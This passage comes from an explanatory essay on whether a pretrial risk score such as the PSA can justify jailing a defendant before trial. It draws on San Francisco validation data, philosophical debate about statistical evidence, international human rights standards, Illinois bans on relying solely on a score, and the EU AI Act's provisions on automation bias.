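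A score avoids Baughman's objection in form only. The PSA adds two points towards its violence flag when a defendant is charged with a violent offence, and nobody has to find that the defendant committed it. In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) studied what happens when police book people on charges that never lead to a conviction. In San Francisco, such charges raised the recommended level of supervision in around 27 percent of cases. Boudin worked for the city's public defender at the time, but the tool's own rules show how a charge alone can have this effect. By the time a charge is dropped and can no longer count against the defendant at trial, it has already counted at the bail hearing.

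### Who has to speak first

The burden of proof is on the side that loses if neither lawyer adds anything to the file. If the prosecution must prove that detention is necessary, the defendant is released. If he stays in jail because the risk assessment sheet reads "no release recommended", the burden has moved to him, whatever the statute requires.

A judge can shift the burden of proof to the defence without meaning to. Suppose she has read the risk score sheet before the hearing and opens by asking the defence lawyer why she should depart from it. The lawyer now has to explain the defendant's two missed court dates before the prosecutor has named a threat or produced a document. New Jersey's rule on prima facie evidence made this legal for a time, but it can happen without such a rule.

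San Francisco data show how much the first arraignment can matter. Skog and Lacoe's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, written for the California Policy Lab at the University of California, examined cases from May 2016 to the end of 2019. Judges had released only 27 percent of the people marked "Release Not Recommended" by the end of the first arraignment, but many of the others got out later. About 3,560 people with that recommendation left jail before their cases ended, some on bail and others under supervision. Only 3,530 people with any recommendation stayed in jail throughout, so at least half of those marked "Release Not Recommended" were eventually released.

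This shows that "Release Not Recommended" poorly predicted whether anyone would later find acceptable terms of release. The sheet may not have caused the early detentions, since judges also read the charges.

### Eighty-nine people out of a hundred

Suppose the defence stays silent and the prosecution offers only the score. Could the score prove that the defendant is dangerous?

Before San Francisco adopted the PSA, a contractor for the foundation that developed it told local officials that people in the highest risk category had an estimated 11.1 percent chance of committing a new violent crime, according to Human Rights Watch. If a court detained 100 of them on that score alone, about 11 would otherwise have been arrested for violence and about 89 would not.

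Later figures are much higher. Skog and Lacoe followed 9,881 people released before their cases ended, 1,139 of whom had the PSA's violence flag.

| Source of the estimate | Flagged people arrested for violence | Unflagged people arrested for violence | Of 100 flagged people, not arrested for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on older San Francisco cases, 2016 | 6% | 2% | 94 |
| National sample used for the PSA | 8% | 2% | 92 |
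| People released in San Francisco, 2016–2019 | 36% | 16% | 64 |

The 11 percent figure is therefore a bad guide to what happened in San Francisco, and critics who still quote it understate the risk. But part of the increase arose because the 2016 test included only arrests in the city, while Skog and Lacoe counted arrests anywhere in California. The PSA also defines violence broadly, as any offence in which someone causes or tries to cause physical injury, including misdemeanor battery. The Chief Probation Officers of California's *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (2025) lists resisting an officer by threats or force among violent offences. An arrest is also only an accusation, so some of the 36 were presumably innocent.

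There is also an error in the other direction. Judges released only about half of the flagged people and probably detained the ones who worried them most. If so, the rate among all flagged people would have been above 36 percent.

Even when 36 percent of the people it flags are later arrested for violence, the flag is a weak basis for jailing anyone. Detaining all 1,139 flagged people would have prevented about 410 of them from being arrested for violence and needlessly jailed the other 729 or so. It would also have missed about 1,400 unflagged people whom police later arrested for violence, more than three quarters of the total. Skog and Lacoe measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, and the flag scored 0.57. The full point total behind the flag scored 0.66, but the judge sees only the flag.

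### Certain of what?

"Clear and convincing evidence" describes how sure a judge must be without settling what the judge must be sure of. A risk score can easily meet the standard for one proposition and fail it for another.

For a flagged defendant in San Francisco, the flag supports a 36 percent probability of arrest for violence, or 11 percent using the contractor's figure. Lawyers often put clear and convincing evidence at around 75 percent, so if the prosecution must prove that he *will* be arrested for violence, it falls far short with either figure.

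Now suppose the prosecution has to prove only that the defendant belongs to a group in which more than 10 percent are arrested for violence. The rate in his group's sample of 1,139 people is 36 percent, with a margin of error of about three points either way. The prosecution would have overwhelming proof without anyone having learned anything new about him.

To jail a defendant as dangerous before trial, a federal judge must find that no conditions of release would *reasonably* assure the safety of other people and the community. "Reasonably" implies that some risk is acceptable, but the prosecution does not have to show that violence is more likely than not. The statute gives no figure for how much risk is too much. A judge can be 95 percent sure that a defendant's risk is 11 percent and still have no legal answer to whether that risk justifies jail.

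The federal wording creates a different problem for a prosecutor who relies only on a score, because the PSA does not estimate how much the risk would fall if the defendant wore a monitor, stayed away from a victim or entered drug treatment. A high score may be a reason to ask whether such conditions would work, but it is not evidence that they wouldn't.

*Salerno* supports the same conclusion, because the Supreme Court described the government as proving an identified and articulable threat. Membership in a group with a known arrest rate is hard to describe as such a threat. The better reading of American law is that a score can support a case for detention but can't justify it alone, though the Supreme Court has not held this about a risk tool.

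### The prisoners in the yard

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem at trial. In an example from the legal scholar Charles Nesson, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other hides, and nobody can tell who hid. If the state prosecutes one prisoner at random, the chance that he is guilty is 96 percent, which is probably higher than in many cases that end in conviction. Most people still think it would be wrong to convict him.

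It is difficult to explain why. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that good evidence must have a causal connection to the fact it is meant to prove. A witness remembers a stabbing because it happened, but the ratio of 24 to 25 has no such link to what this prisoner did. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher argued in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012) that if he were innocent, a witness would probably have testified differently, but the ratio would have been the same. They added that if he will be convicted on the ratio whatever he does, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to stay out of the attack.

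Neither account applies neatly to bail. No prediction could pass Thomson's test as it stands, because a future assault can't have caused evidence that exists today. Under a looser test, evidence would count if it and the feared act might share a cause. A threat against a former girlfriend would pass, because the anger behind it could also lead to an attack. Being 21 would not, since most people that age are harmless and none of them can change their age.

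A criminal record falls between the two. Missing court, unlike standing in a prison yard, is something the defendant did, and the habits behind it may persist. The philosophical objection is therefore strongest against the PSA's points for age and weaker against its points for missed court dates. It is also weaker against release conditions than against jail, since sending text-message reminders to everyone with a moderate score doesn't require a theory of evidence to justify it.

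Choosing the group is a further difficulty. Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian man living in the United States, was caught at a New York airport after swallowing balloons of heroin. The trial judge estimated how much he had carried on seven earlier trips partly from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. A federal appeals court rejected the estimate and required evidence specific to Shonubi. In *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?*, Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001) pointed out that he also belonged to other groups, such as bridge toll collectors, whose average member smuggles no heroin.

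The same flagged defendant has an 8 percent risk when grouped with the PSA's national sample and a 36 percent risk when grouped with people released in San Francisco. Adding race would change the estimate again. Police arrested 20 percent of unflagged Black defendants for violence, compared with 13 percent of unflagged white defendants. Judges are not allowed to use race to predict danger, and the gap may partly reflect where police patrol. But leaving race out is a legal and moral choice, and a court can't decide from statistics alone which group a defendant belongs in.

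### Every forecast is statistical

Defenders of risk scores can fairly reply that a judge who calls a defendant dangerous because of a threat is also generalising, from a belief that people who make threats sometimes carry them out. Frederick Schauer argues more broadly in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence we think of as individual, including eyewitness testimony, also rests on generalisations. If statistics about groups could never justify detention, neither could experience or intuition, and every detention based on dangerousness would be unlawful.

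An explicit number also lets people argue about how much risk is acceptable. A judge who writes "danger to the community" doesn't have to admit that nine out of ten such defendants would have hurt nobody. If the file contains an 11 percent estimate, the defence lawyer can point this out. This is part of the appeal of Slobogin's proposal, which would use published figures to stop judges from detaining low-risk defendants.

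The reply answers the claim that scores are unfit for court simply because they are statistical, but it doesn't show that they prove enough. Jailing someone because of a score becomes harder to justify as the number becomes clearer.

It also assumes that the judge sees a number, and that the number is accurate. San Francisco's judges saw only whether a flag was present, with no percentage that might have made them hesitate. A defence lawyer who cited the 2016 test would have put her client's risk at 6 percent, but the later rate was six times as high. An accurate figure would have weakened the defence's argument as well as the prosecution's.

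Even if all forecasts are statistical, some give the accused much more to challenge. For example, he can deny that he made a threat, but he can't contest the behaviour of the strangers whose records were used to calculate an arrest rate.

### Human rights law and automatic detention

International law comes closer than American law to a direct rule against detention by formula. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans arbitrary detention and provides that pretrial custody should not be the general rule. In its General Comment No. 35 (2014), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, wrote that courts must decide on each person's detention individually and rejected mandatory detention for everyone charged with a particular crime.

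The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights went further in 2013, holding that justice "cannot function 'automatically'", according to Human Rights Watch. The Commission said judges should base pretrial custody on specific facts about the person, not on pre-set formulas, patterns or stereotypes. Human Rights Watch argues that a court can also break these rules if the judge announces an individual decision but has deferred to the tool.

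In *Ilijkov v. Bulgaria* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights considered a law that required detention for serious charges unless the defendant could show no danger at all of flight or further crime. The court held that making the detainee prove this overturned the right to liberty. Under New Jersey's old rule, the charge triggered a recommendation that the defendant then had to answer. This rule was milder, because judges could still refuse to detain, but it raised much the same concern.

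These international standards give an American defendant little help in court. The United States ratified the Covenant but declared that people cannot enforce its main provisions directly in American courts. It signed the American Convention on Human Rights but never ratified it. The standards are also aimed at automatic detention, and a judge who considers the score along with the police report and two short arguments can plausibly deny that the decision was automatic.

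### Bans on relying on a score alone

An Illinois statute bars courts from relying automatically on risk tools. Courts must decide on detention case by case, and may not detain someone on a single factor alone or deny release solely on the basis of a risk tool. The prosecution must prove a threat from the specific facts of the case. If the court uses a tool, the defence is entitled to the tool's scoring system and may challenge its validity.

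The word "sole" is the weak point, since a judge who would have detained a man because of his score can add the charge and the criminal record to the order, and the score is then no longer the only reason given. New Jersey's experience suggests this is a real problem. After the 2018 ruling on recommendations based only on the charge, almost any order with a second reason was safe, and the courts' standard form now includes a printed statement denying sole reliance.

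The evidence from Illinois is more encouraging. After the new law took effect, Cook County judges cited the risk score less and facts raised by the lawyers more when explaining their decisions. But the law changed so much else at once that the ban on relying solely on the score may have contributed little. The statute also forbids judges from deciding on the charge alone, though by 2025 volunteers in Chicago suspected some judges of doing so in gun cases.

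The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that help courts apply the law to the facts of a case as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias" and can disregard the output. A separate provision, in force since February 2025, bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Because of the word "solely," the ban doesn't cover predictions that also use other information, which is the same gap that "sole" leaves in Illinois.

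The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it for uses like these, to December 2, 2027 at the latest. On either date, the duty is too new for anyone to know how it affects courts. The Act also may not cover a tool like the PSA, because it defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and the PSA adds up points from a fixed table.

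Simply knowing that a risk score can be wrong may not change much about how judges use it. Skitka's students knew that their computer aid could be wrong, and nearly all of them still followed some of its false instructions. No study seems to have tested whether bail judges hear more evidence when they are legally barred from relying solely on a score or legally required to be aware of automation bias.

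Rules that remove an option may work better than rules about how judges should think. The PSA's developer replaced its original decision matrix with one without a "Release Not Recommended" cell, so a court that adopts it gets no printed advice to detain. But local officials can decline the change, and San Francisco was still using the old version when Skog and Lacoe wrote.

California courts have also narrowed who may be detained. According to Garry's List's *why is overall crime down but homicide up in san francisco*, the *Kowalczyk* ruling limits detention outside certain categories in the state constitution, which include some violent felonies and sexual assaults. Garry's List is an advocacy site that opposes the ruling, but its account suggests the effect was immediate, citing a Los Angeles Times report that defendants' motions flooded the courts and judges had to revisit earlier detention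 decisions. Neither a high risk score nor a long hearing would now be enough to keep someone in jail who falls outside the permitted categories.
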